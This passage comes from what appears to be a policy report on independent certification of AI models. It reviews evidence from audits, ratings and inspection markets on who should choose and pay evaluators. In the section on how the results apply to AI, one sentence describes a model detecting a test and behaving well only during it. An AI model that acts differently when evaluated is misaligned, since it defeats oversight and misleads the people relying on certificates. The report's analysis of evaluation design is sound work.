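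| Share of firms reported as good | Firm chooses and pays | Firm only pays | Firm does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 74% | 60% | 64% |
| Second study | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| Second study, when the evidence pointed to a bad firm | 42% | 20% | 21% |

The overall differences in the second study could easily be due to chance, but the difference was significant when the firm's probability of being good, based on the evidence, was less than one in three. This is when leniency does the most harm. Payment alone made no detectable difference in either study.

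Firms chose lenient auditors when they could. An auditor who had given good reports more than 80% of the time got the better-paid match in 65% of rounds, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors. A developer that can see evaluators' records could also choose lenient evaluators, who would then get more of the work even if no evaluator changed its standards.

The result on payment is encouraging but narrow. The firms had to pay, and the fee was the same whether the report was good or bad. The experiment therefore supports a compulsory flat fee, with someone other than the developer assigning the evaluator. It provides little evidence about contracts that a developer can decline to renew, because these firms could not stop paying.

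Auditors may also become biased without noticing. Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman argued in 2006 that conflicts of interest can have this effect, which they called moral seduction. If so, even a sincere evaluator could be biased. Pensamiento and Valdés tested for this by asking auditors how likely the firm was to be good. Overall, auditors whom firms had chosen gave no higher estimates than other auditors, and many called a firm good while believing it was probably bad. In the first study, however, chosen auditors who saw poor evidence gave higher estimates than auditors whom firms had paid but not chosen, though not higher than auditors whom firms had neither chosen nor paid. The second study didn't repeat this result.

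Gratitude seems a better explanation. In the first study, the extra leniency appeared among auditors who had the better-paid match and among those who said they felt a strong obligation to the firm. Staff at an evaluator that takes no fee could feel similarly grateful to a developer that had invited them in. Unconscious bias may still matter more in AI evaluation than it did here, because the auditors worked from a simple count of damaged plates, while a reviewer of a company's safety practices has far more room to see what she wants to see.

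### Rare failures and small stakes

Failures in the repair market were common and easy to notice. Half the customers needed the expensive repair, and those who needed it but didn't get it could tell immediately from their payoff. In the versions without liability, reputation or competition, 57% of customers who had just received a working repair bought again in the next round, compared with 32% of those whose repair had failed. But if a bank's AI agent leaks data and nobody notices, the bank won't know to punish the developer.

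The experiment was far too small to reliably include failures as rare as the bank's. Sellers had 7,488 chances to trade across all 16 versions. If each had been a conversation with an agent that makes one serious error in 100,000 conversations, the chance of seeing at least one error would have been only about 7%.

Participants were also more honest than the theory predicts. When neither rule applied and there was no reputation or competition, 27% of the sellers provided the right repair in every round. In the second study, chosen auditors who saw evidence of a bad firm still reported it as bad more than half the time, although a lenient record would have helped them. But participants had little money to gain by cheating. A seller who provided the cheap repair instead of the expensive one saved 4 points, or one euro, whereas a false certificate for a model with thousands of customers could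 be worth millions.

The auditors in the social audit experiment also knew the expected cost of a false report. An AI evaluator doesn't know how likely someone is to discover a false pass, or how much damage the model will do before then. A professional might be more careful than a student because a false pass could hurt thousands of people and end her career, or less careful because a strict report could lose her the client next month while the disaster may never happen. An experiment with students playing for a few euros can't show which is more likely.

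### Do buyers want certified AI?

People can sensibly price an auditor's independence when they have enough information. In a laboratory market in *Do Investors Benefit from Increased Auditor Independence and Auditor Expertise?*, buyers valued an independent or expert auditor at close to what the certification was worth to them on average. Sellers drastically overvalued independence and expertise at first, then lowered their valuations once they saw the results. Auditors kept most of the benefit, especially when sellers knew much more than buyers. Valuing an AI certificate would be much harder for a bank, because it would have to estimate both how often systems that should fail are passed and the cost of failures it has never seen.

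Polls find broad support for evaluating AI more carefully. In Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), 72% of Americans supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully, and half of those supported it strongly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% favoured requiring independent safety standards for AI developers even if that slowed development.

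An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private evaluator that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. In polling for Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, which Kalkar and colleagues also cite, 67% of respondents had a positive impression of the idea and 70% thought it was an important first step. Fathom campaigns for IVOs, so its figures deserve more caution than Quinnipiac's.

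These figures don't measure how much more buyers pay for certified AI safety, or even how much more they say they would pay. The theory needs buyers who will pay more for a model that passed, but these respondents were giving opinions about policy. Someone who wants every developer to meet a standard may not be willing to pay extra for the one developer that already does. Buying a certified model also wouldn't protect them from strangers who misuse AI, while a law might. Just Capital found that support for slowing down was highest, at 78%, among the people who use AI most often. Their continued use is consistent with that support, because one customer who stopped would not delay a release.

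A choice experiment would come closer to measuring a premium. A researcher could show procurement officers pairs of AI agents that differ in price, accuracy and certification, and estimate from their choices how much extra they would pay for certification. If an officer was indifferent between an uncertified agent at $100,000 a year and an otherwise identical certified one at $110,000, her stated premium would be $10,000 a year, though she might not pay that from a real budget. To measure what buyers actually pay, the researcher would need prices and sales for certified and uncertified agents that were otherwise alike. Sales matter because, as in the repair market, much of the seller's reward may come from winning more customers.

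A survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) of Virginia State University, conducted for a Virginia state commission, comes closest to addressing where buyers might want certification. Kalkar and colleagues report that respondents found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses of AI, where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight fell short. Respondents rated IVOs combined with other mechanisms at least as favourably as IVOs alone for catching real harms. Here too, respondents judged usefulness without being given a price.

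If buyers' spending followed the same pattern, a developer could charge more for a certified model only in part of its market. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and only the first use may call for an IVO. Suppose that high-risk uses bring in a tenth of a developer's revenue and that those customers would pay 20% more for a certified model. If the developer could charge them separately, certification would add 2% to its revenue, and that 2% would have to cover both the safety work and the evaluator's fee.

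## Field experiments on independent testing and auditor pay

Trials with real businesses are more persuasive than experiments in which students play for a few euros, because the businesses have more at stake. None of the trials described here involved AI. In Vietnam, researchers gave dairy farmers access to an independent test and measured whether the farmers invested more. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, then measured whether the auditors reported more honestly and whether the factories polluted less.

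### Milk tests in Vietnam

Saenger, Torero and Qaim (2014), in *Impact of Third-party Contract Enforcement in Agricultural Markets*, studied small dairy farmers who sold milk under contract to a large company, Vinamilk. The price depended on the milk's quality, which the company measured and the farmers could not check. The company could therefore report a lower quality than it found and pay less, and a farmer who expects this has less reason to buy good feed. This is a form of hold-up in which the company takes part of the gain by understating quality rather than by haggling.

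The researchers randomly chose half of the farmers to receive vouchers for a test at an independent laboratory, so that these farmers could compare the laboratory's result with the company's. The trial ran for a year from May 2010, with 94 farmers who had vouchers and 90 who did not. *Innovation for Inclusive Value-Chain Development*, a 2016 book from the International Food Policy Research Institute, includes a version of the study with the detailed results.

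| Outcome | Average without vouchers | Difference with vouchers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased feed per cow, per day | 6.9 kg | +0.8 kg (12%) | Yes |
| Milk fat produced in the year | 515 kg | +71 kg (14%) | No |
| Dairy revenue in the year | $6,118 | +$813 (13%) | No |
| Household spending in the year | $4,106 | +$83 (2%) | No |

The vouchers most clearly increased farmers' purchases of feed. The farmers reported these purchases themselves, but the company's records also show higher output among farmers with vouchers. The vouchers had no detectable effect on labour, veterinary services or artificial insemination.

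The evidence on output is weaker than the published summary suggests. The summary calls the increase significant, but it is significant only when the analysis allows the effect to differ among the four centres where farmers delivered their milk. The estimates then imply that vouchers raised yearly milk fat by about 290 kg per farmer at one centre, 135 kg at another and 18 kg at a third, and lowered it by 74 kg at the fourth. With only 172 farmers across the four centres, much of this variation could be chance.

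Household spending rose by about $1,000 among farmers who had trusted the company before the trial. This result disappears if the analysis uses the farmers' full range of answers about trust instead of dividing them into two groups, so it is weak evidence.

The milk's quality, measured by fat and solids content per kilogram, stayed the same. The average price therefore did too, and any extra revenue came from selling more milk. The researchers suggest that the extra feed increased the amount of milk without making it richer because the cows had been short of protein. A developer that felt surer of being paid might likewise spend more on its model without making it safer, if some other improvement brought in more money.

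Only seven of the 94 farmers used a voucher. About half of the farmers with vouchers said they were satisfied with the company's results, and almost 40% said they would feel uneasy about secretly checking on it. The vouchers could still deter cheating, since the company did not know which farmer would order a test. Trust in the company rose in both groups, though more among farmers with vouchers. If farmers without vouchers also became less worried about cheating, the comparison understates the benefit.

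The dairy company, Vinamilk, knew more about the milk than the farmer who sold it, whereas an AI developer knows more about its model than the bank that buys it. The trial therefore cannot show whether buyers pay more once an independent party has vouched for a product. Vinamilk already knew how good the milk was and had agreed to pay more for better milk, and the vouchers made it harder for the company to break that agreement.

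The closest parallel in AI would be a contract that ties the developer's fee to the number of errors in the bank's own records. The bank could blame the agent for its own staff's mistakes, so the developer would want an outsider to check the count. The trial suggests that a right to such a check could increase the developer's investment even if the developer rarely used it. This is evidence that independent testing helps when quality is unverifiable, but it is only weak evidence about quality that the buyer cannot see.

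### Labels on watermelons

Watermelon sellers are more like the developer, since they can judge a melon's sweetness better than their customers can. Bai (2018), in *Melons as Lemons*, found that sellers in a Chinese city nonetheless did not sort or price their melons by quality. She then introduced a label in 40 of 60 local markets, either an ordinary sticker of a kind that people often counterfeit or a mark cut into the melon by laser.

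Sellers with the laser label provided better melons and earned higher sales profits. After the experiment ended, all the markets went back to how they had been. Bai estimates that the extra profit would not have covered the fixed cost of the laser technology for a small seller.

These sellers invested in quality when they had a label that customers could believe and somebody else paid for the equipment. The label was closer to a brand than to a certificate, because no evaluator tested the melons and customers judged them by taste after buying. A developer with thousands of customers could spread the cost of an evaluation far more easily than a fruit seller could. But the bank cannot judge the risk of a data leak by using the product, as the customers in Bai's experiment judged melons by eating them, so it would have to rely on the evaluator's judgement.

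### Who chooses and pays the auditor in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the normal system, a factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. A factory cannot use the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors that file false reports.

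*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had not worked. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

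The researchers worked with the regulator to test a new system among all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to the new system for two years and left the rest in the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

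Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked factories in the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73% of them just within it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit.

The table covers all the pollutants in that round of re-checks. Its last row is calculated from the researchers' estimates and assumes that auditors never reported a legal reading as a violation.

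| Pollution readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Violations that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the example of the bank and a developer that keeps the whole gain, a false-pass rate of 65% would leave the developer with no reason to spend on safety. At 14%, the developer would choose an *e* of about 0.64, compared with 0.8 under a perfect test. Pollution readings differ from AI evaluations, but the comparison gives some idea of how much a change of this size could matter.

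Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. A buyer may learn less from an evaluator's reputation or good intentions than from the terms on which the evaluator was hired.

### What happened to the pollution

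About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

A few very dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including the factories' records of past violations, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in auditors' reports.

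The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% in the old system and about 3 percentage points higher in the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The reduction in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. In the regulator's records, over 70% of responses to readings more than ten times the limit were severe, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit. A severe response meant that the regulator threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off. Factories apparently cleaned up when an honest report would cost them more than the cleaning, which was usually not the case for mild violations.

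The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because their estimate of the factories' cleaning costs includes only equipment.

### Why payment cannot take all the credit

The trial did not separately test the idea that companies should not pay their own auditors, although it is sometimes useful shorthand for that idea. Every factory in the new system had an auditor it did not choose, who received a flat fee that the factory did not pay and whose work could be re-checked. All of these auditors then began receiving accuracy pay at the same time. The sample was too small to test each change on its own, so the experiment cannot show how much any one of them contributed.

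Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would achieve little alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still make up the readings, or pass some of the money back to the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would continue to attract business. An auditor assigned at random would still have to do less than a full audit if the fee did not cover the cost of one.

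Some evidence suggests that accuracy pay raised reported pollution. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, after falling until then. There was no similar jump in the old system. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because something else could have changed between the two years. Auditors in the new system were also already reporting higher pollution than those in the old system in the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy.

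In the laboratory experiment by Pensamiento and Valdés, payment by the firm made no detectable difference unless the firm also chose the auditor, which is another reason not to attribute the Gujarat result to payment alone. Together, the two experiments support taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer and re-checking the evaluator's work more strongly than they support merely sending the developer's fee through a central pool. The Gujarat result also depended on paying auditors enough. The flat fee was nearly twice what factories had been paying, and an AI evaluator paid too little for a thorough test would have a similar reason to do a superficial one, whoever paid.

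Two years may have been too short for people to find ways around the new system. The researchers suggest that auditors and the people re-checking them could eventually collude. Random assignment would make collusion harder to arrange, but the same few colleges might deal with the same audit firms repeatedly.

### More inspections with little effect

A second experiment in Gujarat by the same researchers suggests that better information has less effect than the first experiment implied. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report it in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The regulator's own staff inspected a randomly chosen group of factories twice as often as usual, and these factories increased their compliance only slightly.

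Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator chooses which factories to inspect, half receive less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. The researchers estimate that inspections the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

This fits the pattern of penalties in the audit trial. An extra visit to a factory slightly over the limit produces accurate information, but the regulator is unlikely to punish the factory severely. Still, the regulator did not simply ignore what it learned. Its information about pollution remained poor, and the researchers' simulations suggest better monitoring would reduce emissions.

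In one experiment, randomly assigning auditors to factories helped protect the auditors from pressure, but in the other, randomly choosing factories for extra inspections sent inspectors to many places where they could do little good. A public body with a limited budget for AI evaluation would probably do best to focus on the models it thinks most dangerous and still assign evaluators at random. It would also need to re-check a random sample of results to learn how often evaluators were wrong about the models that seemed safe.

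### How far the results apply to AI

The researchers who ran the Gujarat audit trial promoted its findings within Indian government agencies and to the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Some proposals for AI now copy parts of the trial's design. Whether the design would work as well for AI depends on several features of the Gujarat market.

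Re-checks were possible because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. Some AI tests are even easier to repeat, because a developer can preserve the exact version of a model that the first evaluator tested, and a second evaluator can give it the same tasks. But this requires the developer's cooperation, or a rule that compels it. Reviews of company practices are harder to re-check, since two competent reviewers could read the same documents and honestly disagree about whether the company was careful. Paying reviewers for accuracy might reward them mainly for guessing what the other reviewer would conclude.

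A re-check can also repeat the first evaluator's mistake. If a model detects a test and behaves well only during it, two evaluators using that test will both reach the wrong answer. Factories in Gujarat could similarly run their pollution controls properly on the day of an audit, because they knew when the auditor was coming. The colleges' visits were unannounced. An AI evaluator could also test the bank's agent without notice, through an ordinary customer account, but it would then have no access to the developer's internal documents or to a version of the model without safeguards.

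Pollution is also much easier to find than a rare AI failure. Factories pollute whenever they operate, and more than 40% of the re-checked readings in the old system were over the limit, so re-checks soon exposed false reports. If an agent makes a serious error once in every 100,000 ordinary conversations, a re-check of 10,000 would probably find none, and an evaluator that had dishonestly passed the agent would look accurate. Re-checks should work better for tests that models often fail, such as attempts to get past their safeguards, than for estimates of how often models will fail in normal use.

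Random assignment is easier with many companies and many auditors. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. There are few leading AI developers, and few evaluators have the skills to test their models. If a public body randomly assigned six developers to three evaluators each year, each evaluator would get any given developer about once every three years on average. An evaluator could not rely on leniency to win the next contract, but it might still want the developer's goodwill, or its staff might want jobs there. A trial with six developers would also be far too small to detect an effect like the one on pollution in Gujarat.

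Duflo and colleagues suggest that it may be better to assign an auditor for more than a year when it has to spend a lot of time learning about its client. This seems sensible for a review of an AI developer's practices, which might take months to do well. A longer assignment also gives the evaluator and the developer more time to become friendly, which makes re-checks by somebody else more important.

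The regulator's power to punish may be the hardest condition to reproduce. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories in the sample at least once. The factories' customers had little reason to pay more for cleaner production, just as the bank has little reason to pay more to protect a hospital from a cyberattack, so an honest audit mattered mainly because the regulator might act on it. When errors harm the bank itself, the bank could provide some of the punishment by refusing to buy. For harm to outsiders, the evidence from factories slightly over the limit is discouraging, because they kept polluting about as much as before even though their auditors became much more honest.

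## Records from other certified markets

Researchers designed the Gujarat audit trial, which lasted two years. Other certified markets have run for decades without a planned experiment, and some have records of who got a certificate and what happened next. Certificates in these markets were not assigned at random, so something else could explain the results. In the best-known study, on restaurants, something else seems to explain the most important result.

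### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County had long inspected restaurant kitchens without making restaurants show customers the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card after its next inspection. The card showed an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. For scores below 70, it showed the score itself. By the end of 1998, 80% of restaurants were in cities that required them to display the card.

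Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. When restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so moving from a B to an A was worth roughly $13,000 a year. This is close to a certification premium, although it includes the effect of customers switching restaurants as well as any change in prices.

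Inspection scores also rose, by 4.4 points or about 5%, but the cause is harder to establish. All restaurants started getting cards at their next inspection, so the estimate relies mainly on comparing scores before and after. The county also changed its scoring method in July 1997 and again in March 1998. Jin and Leslie estimate that these changes would have raised scores by about 8 points and 2 points even if kitchens had stayed the same, and they tried to separate this from the effect of the cards. They also recognised that inspectors might have become more generous once a B could cost a restaurant thousands of dollars.

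Jin and Leslie looked at hospital records to check that kitchens had really become cleaner. Admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. This figure was influential, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, attribute the fall to the end of a salmonella outbreak. The outbreak was one of the largest in the state's history, it hit southern California hardest, and its main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, after the outbreak had peaked. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants, but its salmonella cases fell just as much.

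| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces cards) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the southern counties outside Los Angeles, none of which had changed its grading policy in those years. They found about the same "effect" of grading there.

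Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because the benefits would have had to spread across ten counties at full strength within the first three months of 1998. For most of that time, most Los Angeles restaurants did not have a grade card.

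The outbreak seems a much better explanation for the fall in illness. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers responded to the grades is still good. But without the fall in illness as evidence, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors.

Grades may also have less effect when sellers can choose whether to show them. Maricopa County in Arizona made grade cards voluntary in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade being posted online. In theory, nearly every restaurant would display its grade, because customers should assume the worst about one that hides it. Yet many of the best restaurants did not disclose their grades, according to the American Economic Association's account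 of the study. If good AI developers do the same, the bank cannot treat a missing certificate as a sign of failure.

The visibility of the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%. For the bank, a certificate in the product listing might matter more than a long report on the evaluator's website.

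### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

A voluntary certificate can mislead buyers because of who applies for it. TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on the sites' own descriptions of their practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million of the web's most popular sites, both certified and uncertified, using automated tests by a company called SiteAdvisor. The company entered a new email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

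| Websites | Number | Share that the tests found untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

The gap in trustworthiness between sites with and without TRUSTe's seal remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, so the greater complexity of certified sites was not the only cause. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, against 0.17% of trustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

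One possible reason is that a site with a good reputation gains less from a seal than a site with something to hide. In the bank's example, every developer took the test. If developers can choose whether to apply, buyers also have to consider which developers would want to apply.

The comparison's main weakness is that SiteAdvisor's tests did not measure compliance with TRUSTe's rules. A site could send hundreds of emails a week to people who had registered and still qualify for TRUSTe's seal. Edelman replies that users treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. He is probably right, but that means the result is partly about users misunderstanding what the seal certifies. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

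TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, stating that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures show that TRUSTe imposed requirements on applicants, but not that it rejected the ones that deserved rejection. It was not strict after certification. Edelman reports that TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and his study and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

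TRUSTe's membership also seems to have worsened over time. The untrustworthy share of all its certified sites rose from 1.8% in January 2000 to 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman judged past members by their later behaviour, so some may have been better when TRUSTe certified them. The rise fits his explanation that early, reputable members built trust in the seal, and less reputable sites then used that trust.

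BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, so payment alone does not explain TRUSTe's problems. It checked applicants more thoroughly and required them to have a satisfactory record with a local Better Business Bureau. Its members did better in the simple comparison, but only three of them failed the tests, too few to be sure of a difference. Among sites with forms or downloads, its members even appeared to do worse. Thorough checking was also slow, and BBBOnLine eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. A stricter AI evaluator could lose out in the same way if buyers don't know the difference between seals.

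### What changed when sellers began to pay

In 1970, the rating agency Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging the companies. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but no different once the companies paid both agencies.

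Jiang and colleagues estimate in their 2011 summary that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That lowered the issuer's borrowing cost by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bond rules out economic changes that affected both agencies equally, but not some other change at S&P around the same time. The strongest evidence against such a change is that S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose lower credit quality gave the issuer more need of a favour.

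Higher ratings are not necessarily worse ratings, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies became relatively better at predicting default, and quicker to do so, after issuers began to pay. It interprets the higher ratings as better informed. Perhaps companies show more of their finances to an agency they are paying. This could explain why S&P raised its ratings of risky bonds, which outsiders know least about, but it is less clear why bonds with higher fees would have needed the correction more.

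A recent comparison also suggests that who pays a rating agency matters less than which agency it is. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, find that S&P, which issuers pay, is stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, is less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Large and small agencies differ in more than who pays them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of payment, but it does show that an agency paid by the seller can outperform one that isn't.

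Evidence from factory audits is less favourable to having sellers pay the auditor. Clothing and electronics brands often require their suppliers to pass audits of working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. According to a summary of the study, they also reported fewer when the team had visited that supplier before, had less experience or training, or consisted only of men.

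Engineering colleges re-checked audits in Gujarat, but no second team re-checked these factories, so few recorded faults could mean a lenient auditor or a good factory. A supplier may be more willing to pay for an audit it expects to pass, and a factory may have fixed its faults by the time the same team returns. Even so, better factories alone do not easily explain the results on training and experience. Those results are a reason to ask who will test the bank's model, as well as which organisation will sign the certificate.

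Ratings of mortgage securities before the financial crisis are the best-known failure of issuer-pays. In 2011 the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that rating. Issuers had been paying for corporate bond ratings since the 1970s without a failure on that scale. But the mortgage securities were new and complicated, and a few large banks brought the agencies one deal after another. The models of rating agencies predict that reputation will fail to keep agencies honest under these conditions. The agencies also tended to give their most generous ratings to whichever kind of security earned them the most. Payment by the seller thus seems most dangerous when each client is large and the product is hard to judge, and both are true of the most capable AI models.

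### More evaluators, easier passes

Moody's and S&P long dominated credit rating, and critics called for more competition. Fitch then became a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, find that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. The weaker default predictions matter because higher ratings alone could have meant that companies had become safer. Fitch may have grown fastest where ratings were already becoming harder to get right, which would exaggerate the effect of competition.

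Regulators may be able to limit how much competition inflates ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that DBRS, a smaller agency, rated governments' debt relatively leniently as it tried to win business. It also finds that more regulatory pressure on the agencies weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

Vehicle inspections provide a much larger sample. New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested at private garages, which they choose and pay. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Cars may differ between areas with many garages and areas with few, which could explain some of the difference in pass rates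 but less obviously explains the lost customers.

Price restrictions made the problem worse, because garages that could not compete freely on price could still compete by being lenient. A fixed fee for AI evaluators would have the same weakness if developers could still choose their evaluator. Drivers also did not want an accurate test, since other people breathe most of the pollution. For the same reason, a bank might not want an accurate test of whether an AI system can be misused for crime.

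### Breast implants and the certifier's duty

A certifier can also follow the rules and still pass a dangerous product. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. Under European law, makers of medical devices like these hire a notified body, a private certifier approved by a government. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which reviewed its design documents and quality system. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its application.

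TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. It did not examine the company's business records or have any implants tested. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that the invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud.

In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, under the law at the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court also held that the rules existed to protect patients, but left it to each country's law to decide whether a patient could claim damages from a certifier that had failed in its duty. Schmitt lost her case in Germany. French courts disagreed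 about TÜV Rheinland's liability, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found it negligent.

The European Union's newer rules for medical devices require unannounced visits. The equivalent for AI would be to test the model that customers use instead of a special test version. If an evaluator's contract requires it only to review the documents it receives, it may have met its obligations even when the certificate is wrong.

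### Where payment by the seller has lasted

Manufacturers of electrical goods pay laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their products, and shipowners pay classification societies to inspect their ships. Both arrangements have lasted more than a century. Their longevity does not prove they work, since companies also kept buying TRUSTe's seal. Neither offers as neat a comparison as S&P's switch in 1974. But both have several supports that TRUSTe lacked.

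The first is demand from people who lose money when the certificate is wrong. Insurers backed UL's founding in the 1890s because electrical fires were costing them money. Marine insurers started the register of ships that became Lloyd's Register, and ships today usually need a classification society's approval to get insurance. An insurer wants to know about a rotten hull even if the shipowner would rather avoid an inspection. Website visitors had no such body acting for them.

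Certifiers in both markets also keep checking after the initial certification. UL's inspectors visit factories unannounced to see whether current products match the sample that passed. A classification society surveys a ship throughout its life, and if the owner moves to another of the leading societies, the new one must obtain the ship's record and a list of any outstanding repairs from the old one. This makes it harder for an owner to hide an earlier refusal while shopping for a lenient society.

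Accidents and outside inspections then test the certifier's record. Port authorities can detain an unsafe ship, and in Europe and the North Atlantic they publish how ships approved by each society perform. Certifiers also face the threat of liability. After the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts held the Italian classification society RINA responsible, along with the ship's owner and others. TRUSTe's terms, in contrast, prohibited users from relying on its certification.

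The Erika also shows that these supports can fail, since the ship had a valid certificate when it sank. But they seem to deter lenience enough that letting sellers pay their certifiers is usually tolerable.

### Which of these markets AI resembles

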